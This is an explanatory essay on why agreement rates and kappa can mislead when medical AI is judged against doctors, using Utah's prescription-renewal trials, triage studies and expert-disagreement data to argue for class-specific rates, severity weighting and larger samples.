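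### Two proposed repairs

Other statisticians have tried to remove kappa's dependence on the base rate with the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. It is 0.98 for the AI in the running example and 0.94 for the blanket rule. PABAK avoids the paradox only because it is the agreement rate on a different scale, so lopsided base rates inflate it too.

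Gwet (2008) proposed a different coefficient, AC1, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet argues that raters are sure about most cases and guess only at the rest, as if by tossing a coin. If nearly all their answers fall into one category, they probably guessed rarely, so little of their agreement is due to chance. AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of cases the two raters put in one of the categories. In the running example, the AI holds back 2% and the expert 3%, so p is 2.5%, chance agreement is 4.9% and AC1 is 0.99.

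The blanket rule has an AC1 of 0.97. Under Gwet's assumption, its 970 matches with the expert count as signs of confident judgement, even though the rule's output doesn't depend on what the request says.

In an example from Gwet, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. Because they agree 94.4% of the time, Gwet expects such raters to be highly reliable and regards an agreement coefficient near zero as a paradox. That makes sense if the goal is to measure how consistently they apply a method. But if the few people without the trait were the ones in danger, the raters would not have agreed on any of them.

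*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 over kappa when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, as safe renewals almost always would. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 rises as the base rate becomes more lopsided, the reverse of what a correction for chance should do, and that it can be close to 1 even when the raters' decisions have no association. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76, whereas kappa is −0.11. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, but it too gives the blanket rule 0.97.

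### Separate rates for approvals and refusals

A simpler remedy is to report two agreement rates, one for the cases the expert approved and one for the cases the expert refused. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended a similar pair of figures in 1990. The table gives both rates for 1,000 requests, 30 of them unsafe.

| | Running example | Blanket rule | Cautious AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
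| Kappa | 0.80 | 0 | 0.66 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Agreement on the 30 requests the expert refused | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Agreement on the 970 requests the expert approved | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The agreement rate, PABAK and AC1 barely distinguish an AI that stops every unsafe request from a rule that stops none. The last two rows separate them completely, and readers don't need to know a formula to understand them.

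The FDA's 2007 guidance recommends this approach for diagnostic tests that lack a reference standard. It calls the two rates positive and negative percent agreement. These are the last two rows of the table if "positive" means a request should be held back. The agency warns against relying on overall agreement or kappa. It asks companies to publish the full two-by-two table and report both rates as fractions and percentages, with confidence intervals.

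The guidance also asks companies to state how they grouped the cases, because grouping by the new test's result gives different figures. The separate rates in Doctronic's contract are grouped by the AI's decision. In the running example, the expert agrees with 970 of the AI's 980 approvals (99%) and with all 20 of its escalations (100%). Both figures look excellent, but the AI missed a third of the unsafe requests, which is visible only when requests are grouped by the expert's decision.

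Separate agreement rates for positive and negative cases still depend on the base rate if the expert makes mistakes. The FDA shows this with 220 invented subjects, 23% of whom have a condition. The new test and the old one agree on 95.9% of subjects, and positive percent agreement is 90.9%. The agency then quadruples the number of healthy subjects without changing how either test performs on sick or healthy people. Overall agreement rises to 97.5%, but positive percent agreement falls to 76.8%. The old test now wrongly flags 16 healthy people instead of four, and the new test correctly clears most of them, which counts as disagreement. Similarly, when unsafe requests are rare, low agreement on refusals may come from doctors' needless caution as well as from the AI's misses, so someone has to examine the disputed cases to find the cause.

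### The gap in recent medical studies

Several recent studies give both overall and separate figures, and the gap between them can be wide. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* tested whether a language model could find signs in hospital notes that a patient had recently stayed in a long-term care facility. Human reviewers found such a stay in 48 of 1,067 notes at one hospital system, or 4.5%. The model caught 96% of those notes, but its overall accuracy was 93%, lower than the 95.5% a program would have scored by never flagging anyone.

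After the researchers revised the model's instructions, overall accuracy rose to 96% and the share of flags that were correct rose from 40% to 52%. Sensitivity fell from 96% to 94%, a difference of about one patient. That may be a good trade, but readers couldn't detect it from overall accuracy alone.

The contrast is greater in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), in which a language model judged whether medical answers were unsafe. A majority of clinicians considered eight of the 120 answers (6.7%) unsafe. The judge flagged 44% of the answers, including all eight. It agreed with the clinicians on only about 63% of answers, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 93%. Eight answers are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but agreement would have been a poor way to choose between the two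 judges.

High overall agreement can also hide errors on a rare class when there are more than two labels. *TAF-MED* (2026) tests how language models respond to people who say they intend to treat themselves. Physicians labelled 1,200 responses as safe, unsafe or "leaky", and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, matched them on 94.3%. Kappa was also high, at 0.895. But only 48 responses were leaky, and GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.583 on that label, compared with 0.977 for safe responses and 0.946 for unsafe ones. A judge could mislabel all 48 leaky responses and still reach 96% agreement if it labelled the rest correctly.

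### How the choice of cases changes the score

Companies and regulators can raise an agreement rate by leaving out difficult cases. Suppose a trial excludes patients with complicated conditions, which removes 200 of the 1,000 requests, including 20 of the 30 unsafe ones. The remaining 800 contain ten unsafe requests, so the base rate falls from 3% to 1.25% and the blanket rule's agreement rises from 97% to 98.75%. An AI that caught only three of those ten and approved all the safe requests would agree with the expert on 793 of 800, or 99.1%.

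The exclusion may be an excellent safety measure, since it sends 20 unsafe requests to a doctor. But that benefit comes from the exclusion list, and the higher rate is not evidence that the AI can recognise danger. The rate also applies only while the exclusions remain in place. If the company later admits more complicated patients, both the base rate and the AI's sensitivity may change.

Testing an AI on a narrower group than it will serve distorts the results, a problem the FDA calls spectrum bias. The FDA warns that eliminating difficult cases gives an "overly optimistic picture" of a device. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, by Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, lists non-random selection of cases among these errors in medical and behavioural research and finds that it can substantially bias estimates of agreement.

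Escalation also inflates agreement if the count excludes escalated cases. Suppose an AI escalates 100 of the 1,000 requests, including 25 of the 30 unsafe ones, and approves the other 900. It agrees with the expert on 895 of those 900, or 99.4%. The blanket rule would score the same on these cases, because it would approve them all too. The 99.4% doesn't measure how well the AI chooses what to escalate, which is where its skill lies.

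The FDA faced the same difficulty with tests that sometimes give an equivocal result. It advises against discarding those results and suggests, as one option, calculating the figures twice. Here, counting escalations as refusals gives a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 92%. Counting them as approvals gives a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, which is what patients would get if doctors approved every escalation. The gap between these results shows how much the system's safety depends on the people who handle its escalations.

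Researchers can also select cases the other way, adding more unsafe ones to measure sensitivity. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* includes 72 further answers from situations likely to produce unsafe advice. The researchers chose them by the question and the prompt, never by the judge's verdict, because choosing answers the judge had flagged would have hidden its misses. Clinicians found eight of these answers unsafe, and the judge caught seven of those.

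When a test set contains unusually many problem cases, a model's overall agreement with experts is weak evidence of how it will perform in ordinary practice. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 invented kidney patients, 75 of whom were missing a treatment. A model that reported a missing treatment every time would be correct for 75 of these patients, but in a clinic where 10% of patients were missing a treatment, it would be correct for only 10%.

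If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a regulator can put them into the weighted average with the clinic's own base rate and calculate the agreement to expect there. But the regulator can't work out sensitivity and specificity from agreement and the base rate alone. If 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, an AI that agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time could have any sensitivity from 67% to 100%. If five are unsafe, it could have any sensitivity from 0% to 100%.

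## Rare and serious errors: where they fall and how many cases reveal them

Suppose two AI systems each decide 1,000 renewal requests, and each agrees with a perfect expert on 990 of them. System A's ten errors are refusals of safe renewals, and System B's ten are approvals of unsafe ones. Both have an agreement rate of 99%, but System B is much more dangerous. A regulator can put a number on the difference by calculating expected harm:

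expected harm = sum over all error types of (frequency × severity)

Severity is a weight for how bad one error of each type is. If a needless refusal has a weight of 1 and an unsafe approval has a weight of 100, then over 1,000 requests System A's expected harm is 10 × 1 = 10 and System B's is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The table adds a System C, which refuses many safe requests but approves only one that is unsafe.

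| | Needless refusals | Unsafe approvals | Agreement rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 10 |
| System B | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| System C | 50 | 1 | 94.9% | 150 |

System B exceeds the 98% agreement that Utah requires of Legion Health and System C falls short of it, yet System B's expected harm is almost seven times System C's.

People will disagree about which weights to choose, but the ranking often stays the same under different weights. For example, System C does less harm than System B as long as one unsafe approval is at least six times as bad as one needless refusal.

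A weight of 1 can also be too low for a refusal. The American College of Physicians pointed out in its letter to Utah's medical board that interrupting a treatment can cause serious harm, as can continuing it wrongly. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles such as running out of refills. His argument is fair, though he has a commercial interest in it. In Utah, a refusal by the AI normally sends the patient to a doctor, so the usual harm is a delay.

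Unsafe approvals also vary in severity. Doctronic's list of drugs includes vitamin E and fluoride, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding. A realistic calculation would need separate weights for different drugs.

### Emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test

Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, is useful for studying the severity of errors because they have a direction and a size. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a January 2026 test of OpenAI's consumer health service. The main analysis used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with test results and once without. The researchers made 16 versions of each text by varying details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians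 had decided the correct level of urgency beforehand, using clinical guidelines.

Half of the responses concerned scenarios with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
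| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health matched the physicians on 66% of these 480 responses. For the other 480, the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Including those raises agreement to 81%, but the service still sent about half of the patients in the bottom row to the wrong place. Most of the added responses came from scenarios, such as suspected appendicitis, where both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department" counted as correct, so a program that always answered "within 24–48 hours" would have got all of those right.

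The figure of 52% led the coverage of the study, including AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for family physicians. But it comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In four classic emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the six scenarios gives an error rate of 17%, but neither 52% nor 17% is a reliable rate for emergencies in general, because the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

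The pattern of errors is more informative than the error rate. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but failed to recognise those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, it repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A trial with hundreds of ordinary cases and a few strokes could fail to reveal this problem.

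*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six models the same emergency texts and found that the answer format affected the results. When the models replied in free text, judges rated the advice as not urgent enough 50% of the time, but always by only one level, and 34 of the 48 answers told the user to seek emergency care under certain conditions. When the models had to choose a letter, the rate fell to 21%. Some of the apparent failures were therefore milder than the original categories suggest, but the asthma case without test results caused trouble in every format.

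### Newer models and the size of their errors

In the January test, ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5, and models have improved a lot since. *ELICITED* (2026), published in August, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on cases built from hospital records. It uses the five-level scale of US emergency departments, on which 1 is the most urgent, and calculates how often each model underrates a case's urgency by at least one level, at least two levels, and so on.

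The models' ranking depends on how many levels off an answer must be to count as an error. A model that makes fewer errors overall may make larger ones. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made errors of several levels less often than some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A regulator who chose the model that best matched the recorded levels overall might not choose the one with the fewest serious errors.

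If models were less confident when they were wrong, a company could send their low-confidence cases to a doctor. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they placed one of the most urgent patients in the two least urgent levels. But in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), other systems underrated a psychiatric emergency in 23 cases and reported high confidence in all 23. The chatbots also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all rated answers, so their confidence could not have separated the errors from the rest.

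### Errors of omission

In triage, a model has to give some answer, but in most medical consultations it can also fail by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two kinds of error: inappropriate actions that the AI recommends and appropriate ones that it omits. Its 100 test cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

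In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with precautions.

An updated version of the study covers 20 language models and four medical tools that look up clinical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any tested system's advice. This comparison matters where patients would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

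The 80% figure matters for agreement rates because omissions are easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues write that an incomplete answer from a trusted system "looks identical to one that is comprehensive." A doctor can object to a dangerous drug listed in a plan, but to notice that an otherwise sensible plan is missing a blood test, the doctor has to think of the test independently.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test designed to detect omissions, similarly found that all six models had higher average scores for harm from omission than for harm from commission, meaning harmful advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, at 0.79, but it was also the judge, so that result deserves some caution.

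Wu and colleagues may overstate the share of omissions. Their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. They also warn that their figures describe the selected cases and are not rates of harm in clinics. But they used the word "severe" strictly, only when all three physicians rating an action did.

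They give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable when the weights changed slightly. That is a sensible reason when the goal is to rank models, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. With a weight of 24 instead of 100, System B's expected harm would be 240 instead of 1,000. A system that refused 300 safe requests and approved no unsafe ones would then look worse than System B, whereas with a weight of 100 it would look much better.

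Even the physicians' agreement hides differences in how severe they considered an error. They reached 95.5% concordance on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but the rule allowed their scores to differ by up to two points on a nine-point scale. Three physicians who scored an action 7, 8 and 9 therefore counted as agreeing, although by the study's definitions one considered omitting it a mild error, one a moderate error and one a severe error.

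### Errors that cluster

In practice, errors cluster, so a low average error rate doesn't mean a low risk for every patient. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 43 of the 480 responses where only one level of urgency was correct. Of those 43 errors, 28 were in the asthma scenario and none were in the cardiac scenarios.

Errors can also cluster by type of patient. Suppose an AI agrees with doctors on 99.5% of requests from most patients but only 90% of those from a group that makes up 5% of the total. Overall agreement is about 99%. A trial of 250 requests would include only 12 or 13 from the smaller group and about one disagreement among them, too few to show that the AI disagrees with doctors 20 times as often for this group.

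*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study at UT Southwestern Medical Center that tested whether a single detail in a patient's record could change how AI models prioritise emergency patients. The researchers used real records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one in each pair later got worse. They asked the models which patient should go first, then changed one detail and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, a stigmatising label in the record led the models to move some of the patients who were about to get worse down the queue.

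Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender on under-triage, but their data could not rule one out. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the relevant scenarios. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds for white patients. Utah planned to add data on specific patient groups later in the Doctronic trial, after the main safety measures, according to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

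### One system, many copies

Every patient of an AI service uses the same software, so a mistake in it repeats. Suppose one request in 500 involves a combination of drugs that the AI always misjudges. Over 100,000 requests, it makes that mistake 200 times. If 100 doctors shared the same work and five of them always made the same mistake, patients would encounter it about ten times. But once somebody notices the AI's mistake, a single correction fixes it for every patient, whereas a health system would have to find and retrain each of the five doctors.

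A second AI can check the first, but it may share the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different model raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review. Teams of models from different companies also did better than teams of models from one company, which suggests that the errors of different companies' models overlap only partly. But the asthma case in *Evaluation format* was hard for models from more than one company, so using a second model from another company does not guarantee independent judgement.

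Small changes in the input can also cause errors. Every model in the NOHARM study did worse when Wu and colleagues added details that should not have changed the advice. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scenarios, a patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions that left out laboratory values and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them. In scenarios with two acceptable levels of urgency, adding a remark that might bias the answer (an "anchoring" statement) increased the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

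Some users may deliberately mislead an AI, for instance to obtain a drug they should not have. Outside testers found potential weaknesses of this kind in Doctronic's system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops keep the AI from renewing controlled substances. A trial with honest patients can't measure the risk from deliberate deception. Such deception can also become more common, because a person who finds a method that works can repeat it or tell others.

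### Utah's grades for disagreements

Utah considers both the number of disagreements and their severity, which Doctronic grades on a published scale of medical risk. None of the early grades was above "minor-to-moderate", and the State of Utah then told the medical licensing board that the risks were "generally mild". Grading improves on a simple count, because ten disagreements about a routine blood test should not count the same as ten missed drug interactions.

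But the grades cover only disagreements. If a reviewing doctor catches nine of the ten misses in the running example, Doctronic grades those nine, which the doctor stopped before they could harm a patient. Nobody grades the tenth, which the AI and the doctor both approved, although it is the only one that reaches a patient. In the trial's five-month results, the AI and the doctors agreed on about 85% of requests, so those decisions received no risk grade. Most were presumably correct, but the errors among them would be the hardest to notice, especially when the doctor has only the information the AI collected.

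Utah has other ways to learn of such errors. The contract requires Doctronic to report complaints and any known harm from a renewal, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to a doctor. These channels work best when harm is quick and obvious. If a patient's kidneys slowly deteriorate on a drug that should have been stopped, the patient and the company may both fail to connect the damage to the drug. Someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases where the AI and the doctor agreed in order to find errors like this.

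### What 250 cases can reveal

Even if reviewers recognise every serious error and find none in the first 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If a share p of all cases contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors, and for 250 cases it is about 1.2%.

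| Cases with no serious error | True rate could be as high as | Serious errors per 100,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be much lower. But a small trial can easily miss errors that are common enough to matter. An AI that makes one serious error in 500 cases has a 61% chance of making none in 250 (0.998²⁵⁰) and an 8% chance of making none in 1,250. At 100,000 requests a year, it would make about 200 serious errors annually.

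The calculation depends on reviewers recognising serious errors. If they notice only half, a clean record over 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to 2.4%, rather than 1.2%. The cases must also come from the same version of the system. If the company changes the AI after the first 250, the earlier record is weaker evidence about the new version.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. The 1,100 test items in the NOHARM study are not, because they consist of 100 original cases and ten variants of each, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85, so by the usual formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 items provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones. Similarly, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many Doctronic patients return almost immediately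 to renew a second or third prescription. Three requests from one patient provide less information than three from different patients, since an error in the patient's history could affect them all.

Even 250 independent requests are a very small sample for measuring how well an AI recognises danger. If 3% of requests are unsafe, 250 will include seven or eight unsafe ones. If seven are unsafe and the AI stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 35%, slightly worse than that of the AI in the running example, which misses a third of unsafe requests.

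### The chances of passing Utah's thresholds

The Utah Office of AI Policy's thresholds allow Legion at most four disagreements on the first 250 requests and nine on the next 1,000. Because so few disagreements decide the outcome, chance affects whether a system passes. The table shows how often a system would pass if each request were independent and its true rate of agreement with doctors stayed the same.

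| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | almost never | almost never |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Together, the two thresholds are a demanding test of agreement, but the first is much weaker on its own. Once a system passes the first, doctors stop reviewing its prescriptions before they go out. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has a 13% chance of passing it. That system would almost certainly fail the second threshold, but only after handling up to 1,000 more requests, with about 30 disagreements that doctors would discover afterwards.

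Repeated attempts would weaken the first threshold further. If the state let a company try again with 250 new requests, a system with a true rate of 97% would have a 24% chance of passing within two attempts and a 34% chance within three, even if it had not improved.

The thresholds also don't account for severity. Suppose one AI has a true agreement rate of 99.5%, and all its errors are unsafe approvals. Another has a true rate of 98%, and all its errors are needless escalations, which the state counts as disagreements. The first passes both thresholds 96% of the time and the second 0.2%. With the weights of 1 and 100, the expected harm over 1,000 requests is 500 for the first and 20 for the second, so the thresholds would usually admit the system with 25 times the expected harm.

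The thresholds also wouldn't stop an AI that made one serious error in 500 cases and no other mistakes. Even if the doctors caught every error, it would pass both thresholds more than 99.9% of the time. They allow up to 13 disagreements in 1,250 requests, and this AI would produce two or three. Officials could still intervene. The contract for the Doctronic trial, for example, lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy end the trial at any time and for any reason. But intervention would depend on someone's judgement of the individual errors.

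### 250 patients and 192 drugs

Doctronic's original list has 192 entries, and the company's first phase covers 250 patients. If each patient renews one prescription, each drug will be renewed 1.3 times on average. Even if every drug were equally likely to come up each time, about 52 of the 192 would never appear and another 68 would appear only once.

Real demand is less even, because far more people take drugs such as atorvastatin, for high cholesterol, than flecainide, the heart drug that state officials proposed removing from the list. If the 20 most popular drugs accounted for half of all renewals and the rest were equally common, about 83 drugs would never appear in the first phase. It could end with an excellent agreement rate and no evidence about more than 40% of the list.

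Even if every drug were renewed equally often, there would be a 27% chance that none of the first 250 patients renewed flecainide. Agreement data were therefore unlikely to reveal a problem with it.

Experience with one drug tells doctors something about similar ones. The list includes several statins, and an AI that asks the right questions about one probably does so for the others. Legion's narrower range of psychiatric drugs also makes its trial easier to interpret. But many dangers come from combinations, and the 192 drugs can form 18,336 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, and software can check for known interactions before patients take the drugs together. To show from renewals alone that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases for each drug, Doctronic would need about 300 renewals per drug without a serious error, or 57,600 in all.

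## When the experts are wrong or disagree with each other

Real doctors make mistakes, and an AI that nearly always matches them must repeat most of those mistakes. If a regulator knows how often the doctors are wrong, simple arithmetic gives limits on how often the AI can be wrong. Let e be the share of cases in which the experts err and d the share in which the AI disagrees with them. Then:

|e − d| ≤ AI's error rate ≤ e + d

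Suppose doctors judge 1,000 requests and get 100 wrong, so their error rate, e, is 10%. The AI disagrees with them on 20 requests, so the disagreement rate, d, is 2%. At best, all 20 disagreements fall among the doctors' 100 mistakes and the AI is right each time. It still repeats the other 80 mistakes, so its error rate is 8%. At worst, all 20 fall among the 900 requests the doctors judged correctly. The AI then repeats all 100 of their mistakes and adds 20 of its own, for an error rate of 12%.

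| Agreement with doctors who err 10% of the time | AI's lowest possible error rate | AI's highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8% | 12% |
| 95% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |

An AI that is always right disagrees with these doctors only on the 100 requests they got wrong. It agrees with them 90% of the time, so it fails the 98% threshold that Utah set for Legion Health, while an AI that is wrong 12% of the time can reach 98%. A perfect AI would be expected to pass that threshold only if the doctors erred on fewer than 2% of requests, and the later 99% threshold only if they erred on fewer than 1%.

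These limits assume that each case has one correct answer. If two acne creams are equally suitable, the AI and the doctor can choose different ones without either being wrong, so low agreement no longer proves that anyone made a mistake. The minimum of 10% in the last row of the table would then disappear. The other limits would still hold, because an AI that repeats a wrong decision is still wrong, even if the case has several right answers. A perfect AI would therefore agree with the doctor at most 90% of the time, and less often if it sometimes chose a different treatment that was also acceptable.

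Doctors' mistakes can also make an AI's correct decisions look wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, the doctor notices only 20 of them, and the AI escalates all 30. The doctor would record the other 10 escalations as needless. Some of the escalations that Doctronic's reviewing doctors considered needless may also have been correct.

### How often doctors err and disagree

Some of the clearest measurements of expert disagreement come from breast pathology. In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists with those of a panel of three experts, using slides from 240 biopsies. The four possible diagnoses were benign, benign with atypia (abnormal-looking cells), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of diagnoses, according to *Should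 low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of the evidence on DCIS. They mistook atypia for DCIS 17.1% of the time, an error that can lead to unnecessary surgery.

Pathologists agreed with the panel 96% of the time on invasive cancer but only 48% of the time on atypia, as Andrew Beck of Harvard Medical School noted in *Progress in Medicine* (2015). The overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of biopsies and would have been higher if more of them had been invasive cancers. The panel may also have been wrong in some disputed cases, so the pathologists' true error rate could differ from the 24.7% that the comparison suggests.

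Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of benign lesions with atypia. An AI that perfectly reproduced a pathologist's first set of diagnoses would agree with the second set at these same rates, and would fall short of a 98% agreement threshold in all three categories.

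Shared guidelines reduce disagreement only a little. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded DCIS in 425 women. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for the whole group and 0.58 among those who used the British guidelines.

Experts often disagree in psychiatry too, where Legion's AI will work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that in field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement between clinicians on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. Legion's reviewers have an easier task, because they only have to decide whether a stable patient can continue a drug. But they will still have to judge whether someone's depression is getting worse.

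Borgohain and Mariathas examined 29,511 cases from HealthBench in which doctors, usually two per case, decided whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. If each case had one correct answer, at least one doctor would be wrong in every disagreement, so the doctors' average error rate would be at least about 11%, and higher if they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

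Some of those questions, such as whether a reply is suitably cautious, have no single correct answer. But doctors also disagree about facts. In Kaul and Khurshid's 5,105 cases about factual errors, the two clinicians disagreed on 1,258, or 25%.

Removing a few unreliable doctors would hardly reduce the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Better information might help more, since the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This suggests that doctors reviewing renewals would agree somewhat more often if they had fuller patient files, although missing information explained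 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### The K Health and Cedars-Sinai study

When an AI and a doctor disagree, a regulator can ask other doctors which was right. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues did this in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, which studied K Health's AI at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic. The AI asked each patient about 25 questions, consulted the medical record and recommended a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. The doctor could see the AI's recommendations only by scrolling down, and nobody knows how often doctors did so.

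The clinic received 1,023 visits from adults with acute symptoms between June 12 and July 14, 2024. Zeltzer and colleagues kept the 733 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, where earlier research had found the AI accurate. They then removed 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because its confidence was too low, and 45 handled by someone other than a doctor, which left 461 visits.

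The AI and the doctor counted as agreeing only if they chose the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same types of laboratory test and the same referrals. They did so in 262 visits (56.8%) and differed on at least one point in the other 199.

Four experienced physicians then adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements. At least two adjudicators rated each case, and a third joined if the first two were more than one level apart on the four-level scale. Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

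| Adjudicators' rating | AI's recommendations | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the doctor higher in 11.3% and the two equally in 67.9%. The AI's advantage was greatest for urinary symptoms, where it more often followed guidelines and ordered appropriate tests. Doctors did better when patients changed their story during the video call, and sent fewer people to the emergency department needlessly.

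In a press release, K Health (2025) said its AI had "matched doctors' clinical decisions in two-thirds of real patient cases". But the decisions matched in only 57% of visits. The two-thirds figure is the share of visits in which the AI and the doctor were rated equally good or equally bad.

Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, criticizes the study for covering simple complaints and leaving out the 21% of otherwise eligible visits in which the AI was not confident. An AI that can skip its hardest cases has an advantage over doctors, who must see every patient. The adjudicators also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the adjudication. The American Council on Science and Health's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* makes similar objections and calls the study a "dress rehearsal".

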